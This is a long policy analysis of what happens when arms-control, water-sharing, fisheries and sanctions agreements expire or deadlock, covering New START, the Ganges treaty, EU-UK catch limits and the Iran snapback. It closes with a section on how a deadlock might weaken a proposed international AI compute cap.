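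The secretariat's 2010 paper covered only the ratification gap. Its idea of provisionally applying an extension of the old limits might also help a little in a bargaining deadlock, since states that cannot agree on new shares may still agree to keep the old ones for a year. But the parties have to negotiate this extension, and any state that would rather have no limit can refuse it. A deadlocked regime therefore needs either a fallback that the parties agreed on earlier or governments willing to restrain themselves without one.

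## Do states keep to limits that have expired?

Washington and Moscow first kept informally to expired limits in 1977, when their earliest agreement on strategic weapons (long-range missiles on land and at sea, and heavy bombers) ran out. They then kept for several years to a treaty that the US Senate never approved, and later went through a fourteen-month gap between two treaties. Since 5 February 2026 they have again had no limits in force.

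### The earlier gaps

The 1972 Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, a product of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and capped those on submarines. It ran for five years, and both governments expected a fuller treaty to replace it. They were still negotiating that treaty, SALT II, when the agreement expired on 3 October 1977. Shortly before the deadline, each had issued its own statement promising to do nothing inconsistent with the old limits as long as the other showed the same restraint. The Soviet Union, which was adding new missile submarines, removed launchers from older ones to stay under its ceiling. The arrangement lasted until Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979.

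SALT II limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 later, with lower limits within that total on those carrying several warheads or cruise missiles. In January 1980, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never voted. Both governments still kept to the main limits. Sokov (2026), in *End of New START*, says they reached this understanding in 1981 and credits it with preserving some stability until they signed START I, the first treaty to cut strategic arsenals, in 1991.

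The understanding did not last that long. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but as president he said he would not undercut it while the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not take the United States over a ceiling. The treaty was never ratified, and even if the Senate had approved it, it would have expired on 31 December 1985. In May 1986 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and announced that the SALT limits would no longer determine American forces. That November the US Air Force exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 for missiles with several warheads and bombers with cruise missiles by fitting one more B-52 with cruise missiles. The Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

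START I expired on 5 December 2009. The day before, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had promised to go on working in its spirit. Their negotiators had begun work on a successor only that summer because, according to Sokov, the previous US administration had shown no interest in arms control. The two presidents signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Between the two treaties, inspections stopped, and American monitors left the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, where they had checked what left the plant. A 2002 treaty stayed in force, but it provided for no inspections, and neither side had to meet its ceiling of 2,200 deployed warheads until the end of 2012. Both were already cutting towards that figure, so neither had much reason to build up during those fourteen months.

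No treaty in force limited the US and Soviet offensive arsenals for the seventeen years before START I took effect in December 1994. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists are therefore not quite right when they write, in *The Aftermath*, that 2026 is the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic weapons. The arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026), in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, credit this objection to Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, but they still count the 1972 treaty on missile defences as a limit that remained. Although Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts New START as the eighth agreement in the series, a good part of the half-century of strategic arms control consisted of informal adherence.

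### New START lost its monitoring first

New START was a hurried treaty. Sokov describes it as a placeholder that restored inspections and data exchange, lowered the ceiling on warheads from 2,200 to 1,550 and left the controversial questions to a later treaty, which nobody negotiated. NTI's *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, gives three limits for each side:

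- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers in total, whether deployed or not.

The third limit guarded against breakout, since a state with many spare launchers could bring them into service quickly. Because the two sides had equal shares, they argued over which weapons and countries the cap should cover rather than how to divide it.

Before the treaty's monitoring broke down, the two sides had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications about their forces, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

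New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Joe Biden agreed to the full five years within days of taking office in January 2021, so the treaty could not be extended again.

The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START in 2020 because of COVID-19. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. He promised that Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits, but it stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own.

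The United States called the suspension unlawful because the treaty does not provide for one. Russia relied on the Vienna Convention, which Sokov reads as permitting suspension at any time unless a treaty forbids it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which lets a single state suspend a treaty only if the treaty allows it, the other parties consent, or there are special grounds, such as another party's serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances.

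Russia last declared 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers as of 1 September 2022, one warhead below the limit. The United States last declared 1,419 on 662 as of 1 March 2023. In January 2025 the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits during 2024, but it thought that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of the year, and it could not certify that Russia had complied (quoted in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026).

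The limits lasted three years longer than the monitoring. Sokov thinks the serious damage came in 2023 and expiry only made it permanent.

### Who agreed to what in February 2026?

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data sharing. Donald Trump first said it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The day before the deadline, Russia's foreign ministry said it had received no formal reply.

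Accounts of the following two weeks conflict. On the day of expiry, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported a deal that American and Russian envoys had discussed in Abu Dhabi. A US official said the two sides had agreed "to operate in good faith" and to start discussing an update. Another source said both would in practice observe the terms for at least six months while they negotiated. Axios added that the arrangement would not be legally formalised, and the Federation of American Scientists noted that neither president had yet approved it.

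Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said she was not aware of any such deal. In a post, Trump called New START "a badly negotiated deal" and asked for a new treaty instead, which Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* treated as a refusal. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed on 6 February that both sides had an "understanding" to act responsibly and begin talks soon. But when reporters asked him about the six months, he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to Fortune (2026).

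On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits conditionally, and that he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to abandon them. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, was asked whether he knew of a gentlemen's agreement. "I know of no such agreement," he replied, adding that the matter was still in the president's hands. The Libertarian Institute, an advocacy site, reported the exchange in *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026), but his answer is consistent with his other public statement, in which he said that the United States had rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal".

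Most of this can be true at once. Envoys probably did discuss six months of restraint, but Trump never adopted the idea. Peskov's "understanding" covered responsible conduct and future talks, not numerical limits. Russia had made a conditional, unilateral pledge, while the United States had promised nothing and announced no increase.

Russian accounts from later in the year describe the offer as a failure. In November the leaders of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, expressed regret that nobody had implemented the proposal, the state-owned outlet Sputnik reported in *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). The business daily Kommersant wrote in *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) that the two countries had no treaties, tacit understandings or talks on limits. Moscow has an interest in presenting itself as the side that tried,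 but the American record does not contradict it on this point.

American opponents of the offer thought it would bind only the United States. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, argues that Russia had ignored the treaty's terms for years and that the United States may soon face two nuclear equals, Russia and China. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said that limits set in 2010 no longer suited a world in which China was expanding its arsenal so fast. NTI cites Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile is in the low 600s, nearly triple its 2020 size, and on course to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030.

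Sokov conceded that accepting the offer would have been largely symbolic but saw no harm in it. Gottemoeller told senators that the United States would be worse off if it had to respond to China while Russia rapidly loaded extra warheads. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, wrote in *Life after New START* (2026) that the opponents also did not want the deadline to pass quietly, because people might then get used to the idea that numbers can stay under control without a treaty, and a build-up would become harder to justify.

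Before the treaty expired, Podvig described a scenario in which the United States would declare itself free of obligations but neither load more warheads nor promise not to. He called this silently accepting the Russian offer, and did not think it particularly likely. Ten months on, this scenario is the closest match to the public record.

### What each side has deployed since

Nobody outside the two governments can say exactly. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes a yearly count of nuclear forces, notes in its latest chapter on them that treaty declarations stopped being a source of data when the treaty expired. The best public estimates date from February and March 2026, so they describe the forces each side had at about that time.

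Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on deployed missiles and another 300 at bomber bases. The treaty counted one warhead per bomber, however many it could carry, so by its rules the United States was well below the limit of 1,550. For Russia they estimate about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 is 46 over the limit, yet they conclude that Russia "appears to remain below the limits". These need not conflict, because some submarines may be in overhaul and an outside estimate cannot be exact to within 3 per cent. But estimates this imprecise would tell the public little about a small breach.

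As far as open sources show, neither side had loaded extra warheads by late November 2026. In July Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute, told the radio station NSN (2026) that the United States would probably build up but had not decided to. The lack of reports is weak evidence of restraint, because Lewis expected American submarines to return from port with more warheads aboard and said that the Russians would not know. Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen, after 1 March 2026, missile tubes that the navy had disabled under New START.

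### What came of the talks

At the Abu Dhabi meeting, the two armed forces agreed to resume regular high-level contact, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. Negotiations on a new limit did not follow. In August, six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant reported that Washington had declined a dialogue under the current conditions.

The next opening was the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met on 19 November 2026, the first time the three countries' leaders had met in this format. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated the 1985 formula that a nuclear war cannot be won. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits.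 Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a mechanism for communicating in crises.

Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will cut his own arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, but Kang still describes the demand as Chinese policy. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also assumed that China's position had not changed. The day after the summit, he told Interfax (2026) that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with the United States alone or among all three countries.

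### What makes informal adherence hold?

Three conditions are usually offered to explain why states keep to expired limits: each side can see the other's conduct, neither gains from a quick breach, and talks on a replacement are under way. The four cases all involve the same two rivals, so they are a narrow test, but they do allow the conditions to be considered separately.

| Case | Can each side see the other's conduct? | Gain from a quick breach | Talks under way | Result |
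|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1977–79 | Yes, by satellite | Small, since new launchers take years | Yes | Both kept to the limits |
| SALT II, 1979–86 | Mostly, with disputes | Small | For most of the period | The United States passed one ceiling in 1986 |
| START I gap, 2009–11 | In part, without inspections | Small, since both were cutting | Yes | A new treaty after 14 months |
| New START, since 2026 | Launchers yes, warheads poorly | Larger, through stored warheads | No | No known breach after ten months |

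How well each side can check the other depends on what the agreement counts. SALT mostly limited launchers, because missile silos and submarines can be counted from satellite images. New START's most important limit was on warheads, and a missile in its silo looks much the same whether it carries one warhead or three. Inspectors therefore chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads.

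Satellites and other intelligence can still catch a large breach, which is enough for a government that can tolerate a few dozen extra warheads but worries about hundreds. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the State Department relied on these sources to find that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit in 2024. One of the Federation's authors has proposed "cooperative technical means", in which each side would help the other's satellites count its launchers and bombers. Podvig adds that the two governments could exchange data without a treaty, but inspectors need one, partly because it gives them legal immunity. He expected Russia to refuse even to exchange data. Without the data, Kristensen and colleagues expect their own confidence to fall each year, and government analysts presumably face a milder version of the same problem.

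The temptation to move quickly is greater now than it was under SALT. A state that wanted to exceed a launcher limit in 1978 had to build more launchers, whereas in 2026 the United States and Russia both have warheads in storage and missiles with room for them. The estimates below are from the Federation of American Scientists, except the loading time for Russian land-based missiles, which is from Kristensen and colleagues.

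| Where the warheads would go | Possible American increase | Possible Russian increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarines | About 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Up to several years |

If both sides did everything possible, each could nearly double its arsenal. But the fastest step, putting live weapons on bombers, exposes the weapons to accidents and theft, and the other steps are slow enough for the rival to notice and respond. Sokov calls the strategic balance "highly resilient" and expects the programmes now under way to have little effect on it for several years. If he is right, neither side would gain much by moving first. Podvig similarly thinks Moscow does not need more warheads.

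China's growing arsenal weakens this argument, because informal adherence between the United States and Russia does not limit it. An American planner who wants more warheads to cover Chinese targets has a reason to exceed the old limit even if Russia keeps to it, and Russia would then have to respond to an increase that was not aimed at it. In the SALT years, other countries' arsenals were too small to matter much to either side.

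Negotiations matter less to whether states keep to expired limits than the usual explanation suggests. Sokov observes that negotiations were under way and a successor was in sight during the earlier gaps, which is true of SALT I and of the START I gap. A government that breaks a limit in those circumstances also risks the deal it is trying to get. But the United States passed the SALT II ceiling in November 1986, less than two months after Reagan and Gorbachev discussed deep cuts at Reykjavik. The New START limits have apparently held for ten months without negotiations. Ten months is a short time, and talks may matter more once staying within the old limits becomes a burden.

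The burden of compliance explains the record better than the other three conditions do. Reagan kept to SALT II while that meant retiring old submarines, and gave it up when he would have had to retire more of them to make room for bombers he wanted. In the gap after START I expired, both sides were shrinking their forces anyway. Today, according to the Federation of American Scientists, each country has planned its nuclear modernisation on the assumption that neither will exceed New START levels, and both programmes are late, so the limits currently forbid little that either side is ready to do. The EU found its unratified Kyoto target easy to keep for the same reason. The Soviet Union was the exception in the late 1970s, when it gave up usable launchers to honour an expired agreement. At the time, it could see American conduct clearly and wanted the treaty that was coming.

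Russia's pledge also has an end date, 5 February 2027. Putin offered one year and said he would then consider whether to continue. Podvig expected Moscow to announce then that it had no choice but to follow the United States, but he was assuming an American build-up, and none has become public. If none has by February, Russia would give up almost nothing by renewing the pledge. Renewing it would also commit Russia to very little, since the Kremlin set the condition itself and would decide, without inspectors or shared data, whether the United States had broken it.

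## Can the fallback be set so that it presses states to agree?

Russia gives up almost nothing under its pledge on warheads, so the pledge puts little pressure on anyone to negotiate. Drafters can decide in advance what each party will lose if negotiations stall. They can cut the old quotas, let an outside body set the number the parties couldn't agree on, or change which side needs to win a vote.

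A fallback pushes both sides towards a deal if both would lose under it. In the earlier example of a rollover at 90 per cent, neither state received the missing tenth, so A and B could both gain by agreeing. Suppose instead that A keeps what B loses. B's fallback is still 36 points, but A's is now 64, which adds up to the full 100. A deal would leave nothing extra to divide, so A has no reason to offer B more than 36.

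As with the deadlines in the world trade talks, each party must also believe that the others will trigger the fallback and not postpone it.

### A tenth of Bangladesh's water

The Ganges flows from India into Bangladesh. Since 1975 India has been able to divert water at the Farakka Barrage, about 20 kilometres upstream of the border. In December 1996 the two countries signed a treaty that divides the dry-season flow at Farakka, from 1 January to 31 May, in ten-day periods. India's Ministry of Water Resources provides the text in *Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka*. If the flow is 70,000 cusecs (cubic feet per second) or less, each country gets half. Above 75,000, India takes 40,000 and Bangladesh takes the rest. From 11 March to 10 May, each country is guaranteed 35,000 cusecs in alternating ten-day periods.

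The governments are supposed to review these shares every five years, or earlier if either asks. If a review ends without agreement, Article XI requires India to release at least 90 per cent of Bangladesh's share until the two settle on new flows.

This looks like the reduced rollover in the example, but India keeps the missing tenth. On the average flows that the treaty uses, Bangladesh's share for 11 to 20 April would fall from 27,633 cusecs to 24,870, and India would keep the other 2,763. India therefore loses nothing if a review fails, and may gain. The clause protects Bangladesh from a deeper cut, but asking for a review puts a tenth of its full share at risk. India apparently never used the clause to reduce its releases.

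The floor also drops when the river's flow does. A 1977 agreement guaranteed Bangladesh at least 27,600 cusecs however little water reached Farakka, according to BDI's *The Ganges Water Treaty of 1996* (2022). If the flow dropped to 50,000 cusecs in early March, the 1996 formula would give Bangladesh 25,000, and a failed review could reduce that to 22,500.

Low flows have been a problem even without a failed review. ISAS (2022), a research institute in Singapore, cites a study that found Bangladesh received less water than it should have between 1997 and 2016. *A critical review of the Ganges Water Sharing arrangement* traces the continuing conflict partly to an incorrect projection of future flows, and adds that the alternating guarantees often leave one country with very little water.

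### What Article XI leaves out

Article XI applies only "for the period of this Treaty", which Article XII sets at thirty years, renewable by mutual consent. That period ends on 12 December 2026. The 90 per cent floor therefore applies if the governments fail to agree after a review, but it ends if they fail to renew the treaty. Unless they agree on something, India will have no duty under the treaty to release any particular amount when the next dry season starts on 1 January 2027.

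An earlier gap hurt Bangladesh badly. According to IMPRI's *Revisiting India*, two temporary arrangements followed the 1977 agreement, the last expired in 1988, and the countries then had no sharing framework until 1996. Sheikh Rokon, of the Dhaka environmental group Riverine People, told AFP that in those years at least three rivers almost dried up and Bangladesh's largest irrigation project stopped working for lack of water (Khaleej Times, *Bangladesh presses India for new deal before Ganges water treaty expires*, 2026). Rokon is a river campaigner, and drought may have contributed, but nobody reports comparable harm to India.

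Bangladesh has asked for less as the deadline has approached. On 8 October its water minister wanted a new or revised treaty with a guarantee like that of 1977, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Bangladesh Discuss Ganga Water Sharing via Joint Commission*. By late November the minister of state for foreign affairs was asking only to renew the existing text and ruled out a new one, according to ABP Live's *Bangladesh Seeks Renewal Of 1996 Ganga Water Treaty With India*. The ministers may simply have disagreed, but one would expect such a retreat from the side that has more to fear from a lapse.

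India has moved much less. Bangladesh sent two letters and was still waiting for a reply. On 1 December India's foreign ministry said only that the two governments' Joint Rivers Commission was the place for such talks (Hindustan Times' *Structured bilateral mechanism between India and Bangladesh*). The commission's last confirmed meeting of ministers was in 2022. As of 2 December neither government had announced a renewal, and the last sharing season under the treaty was already over (Hindustan Times' *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry* (2026)).

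Politics partly explains the silence. Sheikh Hasina, the Bangladeshi leader who signed the treaty, fled to India in 2024 and is still there, and the two governments have been on bad terms since. According to ABP Live's *When Treaties Expire*, the Indian states of West Bengal and Bihar also want water for drinking, farming and industry. Some Indian voters would gain from a lapse that harms Bangladeshi farmers.

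Bangladesh can try to improve its own fallback. In May it approved a barrage on its stretch of the river, which would let it regulate the flow itself, but the barrage could not be ready by January.

A clause that outlasted the treaty would have spared Bangladesh this situation, but it would not have given India a reason to hurry. A rule that did so would have to make delay worse for India too, for example by increasing the amount of water India must release with each year that passes without a deal. India would have had to accept such a rule in 1996, when it already controlled the barrage.

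### A catch limit from outside

The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and the UK gives each side a fixed percentage of every fish stock they manage together, so the annual talks are mainly about the totals. According to *Trade & Cooperation Agreement*, a briefing by the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, the two sides must agree on the next year's limits by 10 December. If they fail, they must resume talks at once. If a stock still has no limit on 20 December, provisional arrangements apply from 1 January.

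Under Article 499 of the agreement, each side sets a provisional limit at the level advised by the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that also advises on mackerel, and takes no more than its usual share. Neither government chooses the total, and neither can increase its share by waiting.

This avoids two faults of an ordinary rollover. The cap stays current because the scientists revise their advice as the stock changes. And a concession this year does not worsen anyone's fallback next year, which is what Dziuda and Loeper wanted from an outside measure.

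If talks fail, both sides lose roughly in proportion to their shares. Suppose the EU has 60 per cent of a stock and the UK 40 per cent, the fallback is the advised catch of 10,000 tonnes, and both governments would prefer 12,000. Without an agreement the EU loses 1,200 tonnes and the UK 800, so both have a reason to settle. But if the UK prefers 10,000 tonnes, it already has what it wants and can refuse any higher figure. The more cautious side then gets its way, which protects the fish but puts pressure only on the other side.

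The automatic rule has another weakness when the advice is to catch nothing. Many species swim together, so boats fishing for haddock also catch some cod, and a cod limit of zero would force the haddock fishery to close too. The agreement therefore treats such stocks as exceptions to the rule. In their deal for 2026, the two sides set special limits for accidental catches of these species, according to Press Club Brussels. Governments thus still have to negotiate a figure in the cases where following the advice would do the most harm to their fisheries.

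The fallback has had little testing. The agreement was signed on 30 December 2020, ten days after the cut-off in its own timetable, so the rule could not work as designed in the first year. According to the later UK government record, the two sides settled limits for 2021 and some for 2022. The talks on 2026 were the sixth annual round, and they ended in time for EU ministers to meet on 11 and 12 December 2025, according to the fishing industry blog Through the Gaps (2025). The fallback does not deserve all the credit for this, because talks about a total are much easier when nobody can reopen the shares, as the mackerel parties have found.

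The annual talks have also had lower stakes since 2025, because a failed round would no longer threaten to exclude boats from the other side's waters. In June 2025 the EU-UK Partnership Council (2025), which oversees the agreement, decided that the two sides could settle full access for several years at once, including years with provisional limits. According to the Scottish Government, they then set full access from July 2026 to June 2038. The remaining pressure to agree therefore comes from the catch figures alone.

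### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes to stop them

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the usual rule of consent. It was not a quota regime, because it limited one country's programme and did not divide a total. Iran accepted limits, including a requirement to export enriched uranium above 300 kilograms, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the United States and the EU.

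Normally, the Council would have needed a new resolution to bring the sanctions back, and any of its five permanent members could have vetoed it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* works the other way round:

- A participating state notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
- The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president has to.
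- If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions apply again at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

A veto thus restores the sanctions, whereas it would usually block them. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, call this a mirror image of the normal procedure. Some UN sanctions committees had already used a milder version, where a decision stands unless the members reject it by consensus. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned that the procedure could one day defeat an American veto. Sievers and Daws answer that all five permanent members had to accept this arrangement first and would have to accept any future one.

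The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, when the resolution and the old sanctions would both have ended for good. But Paragraph 9 cancelled that expiry if the sanctions had already returned. A state that used the snapback in time could therefore make the fallback outlast the deal's deadline, unlike the Ganges floor, which ends with its treaty.

### Using the threat before it expired

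The United States was the first to try, notifying the Council in August 2020 although it had left the deal in May 2018. In a letter that the UN Security Council (2020) circulated, it argued that the resolution listed it by name as a participant and that leaving a "non-binding political arrangement" could not change this. Most members rejected the argument, and the relief continued.

France, Germany and the UK triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the UN's nuclear inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned seriously to negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the agency, which several Council members welcomed, but the Europeans said Iran had not met their conditions.

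On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against, and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so it failed without the need for a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a further extension, which lost by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

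The end date probably pushed the Europeans to act. Their threat would expire in late October, so they had to carry it out before then or persuade Iran to prolong it. Russia and China wanted an unconditional six-month extension, which would have preserved the threat but also suggested that the Europeans would not carry it out.

The threat probably could not have moved Iran much by then. The United States had restored its own sanctions years earlier, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, so the fallback could add only a little to what Iran was already suffering. Iran had also said from the start that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying, but that threat had lost most of its force because, as France told the Council, Iran had already exceeded every limit in the deal.

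### Was it legal?

The British representative argued that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. According to UN News (2025), Russia replied that the three had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Under that procedure, a complaint goes to a joint commission for 15 days, then to foreign ministers or an advisory board for another 15, and back to the commission for up to five. Under the deal, the notification should describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust these steps.

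Iran objected on different grounds, arguing that the three European states had broken their own commitments and so had no standing to complain, according to *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. China blamed the United States for wrecking the deal in the first place.

The wording supports the Europeans' argument. The Council's resolution only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure, and the paragraph that starts the 30 days requires only a notification. The objection about standing is stronger, because it would be odd for a state to abandon a bargain and then enforce it. But the resolution does not prohibit this, and no court has settled the question.

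Russia and China still hold that the sanctions expired with the resolution on 18 October 2025, while the UK insists that the sanctions bind every member state. A fallback can press two parties to agree only if both expect the same one, and here each side believes the law supports its own version of the fallback.

The reversed vote also covered only the sanctions, so Russia and China kept their veto over monitoring. The return of sanctions was meant to revive a committee and a panel of experts to monitor them, but Council members have to agree on who chairs the committee and who sits on the panel. By September 2026 the committee had no chair and could not work, and Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate,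 although 11 of the 15 members supported it.

France says it will look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team of willing states, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). IAEA inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's uranium stock since the June 2025 strikes. They last put it at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. A new war in Iran had reached a stalemate by September 2026, and China's ambassador described the nuclear talks as "deeply deadlocked".

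### Who pays for delay

| | Ganges treaty | EU-UK fisheries | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the fallback | A review that ends without agreement | The date, 20 December | One participant's complaint, then a failed vote |
| What then applies | At least 90 per cent of Bangladesh's share | The scientists' total, divided by fixed shares | The old UN sanctions |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Bangladesh | Both sides, unless one prefers the lower total | Mainly Iran |
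| What happens at the agreement's end date | The floor ends too | No end date is set | Sanctions stay if they have already returned |

The EU-UK fallback is the most credible. It starts on a set date without either side having to accuse the other, and its effects are mild enough that neither government has much reason to stop it. Those mild effects also limit the pressure it puts on them to agree. The Iran fallback was harsher, but a government had to choose to start it, and the others could then dispute whether it had started.

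A harsher fallback is less credible, because its targets will contest it more and the other parties will hesitate more to use it. Drafting cannot fully remove this problem. An automatic start reduces the hesitation, since the fallback then takes effect if no one acts. It does less to stop the targets from contesting the fallback, as the fight over the expert panel shows.

The Ganges and Iran cases also show that when a fallback hurts mainly one side, either side may still hold out. On the Ganges, the state it hurts wants a deal but cannot get one, because the other state loses nothing by waiting. The fallback hurt Iran too, but Iran had little left to lose and would not accept the terms. The total krill catch limit, which stayed in force after its division lapsed, also puts pressure mainly on one side, the fishing states.

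Equal percentage cuts will not always spread the burden evenly either. A 10 per cent cut immediately constrains a state that has the capacity to exceed its quota, but it may not affect one that was not using its whole quota.

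## How would a deadlock weaken an AI compute cap?

As far as public sources show, no two states had agreed on a compute cap by early December 2026. But researchers have drafted such caps in enough detail to work out what would happen if states adopted one and then could not agree on how to change it.

### Where the talks stand

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a cap would need both countries. At their 2024 talks on AI risks in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser during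 the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to restrict any capability "as being a trap".

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to continue talks on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two sides to notify each other of incidents but not to discuss comprehensive governance. In November Bessent said the new dialogue had begun and he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue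 Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). None of these plans would limit computing power. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries, and that still seems right.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the major laboratories in June 2026 to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. The Fudan account adds that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that at the World Economic Forum that year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Their worry reflects a common objection, described in Gan's *Agreements Have a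 Clock* (2026), that a government that restrains only its own industry may lose the lead to a foreign programme.

### What the proposals would limit

The fullest draft of an AI compute cap comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Developers could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

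The ban would start slightly below the frontier of its time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An earlier draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), used the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and would have required states to regulate developers above 10²¹ FLOP. Finke sets no figure, but he assumes a limit like MIRI's and asks when states should relax it.

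These limits apply to each training run and do not divide a total, so the drafts have a cap and monitoring but no shares. They therefore avoid the dispute over shares that has held up the mackerel talks. A similar dispute could arise under MIRI's draft, which lets the governing council limit the world's annual production of AI chips, because the council would then have to decide whose factories make fewer.

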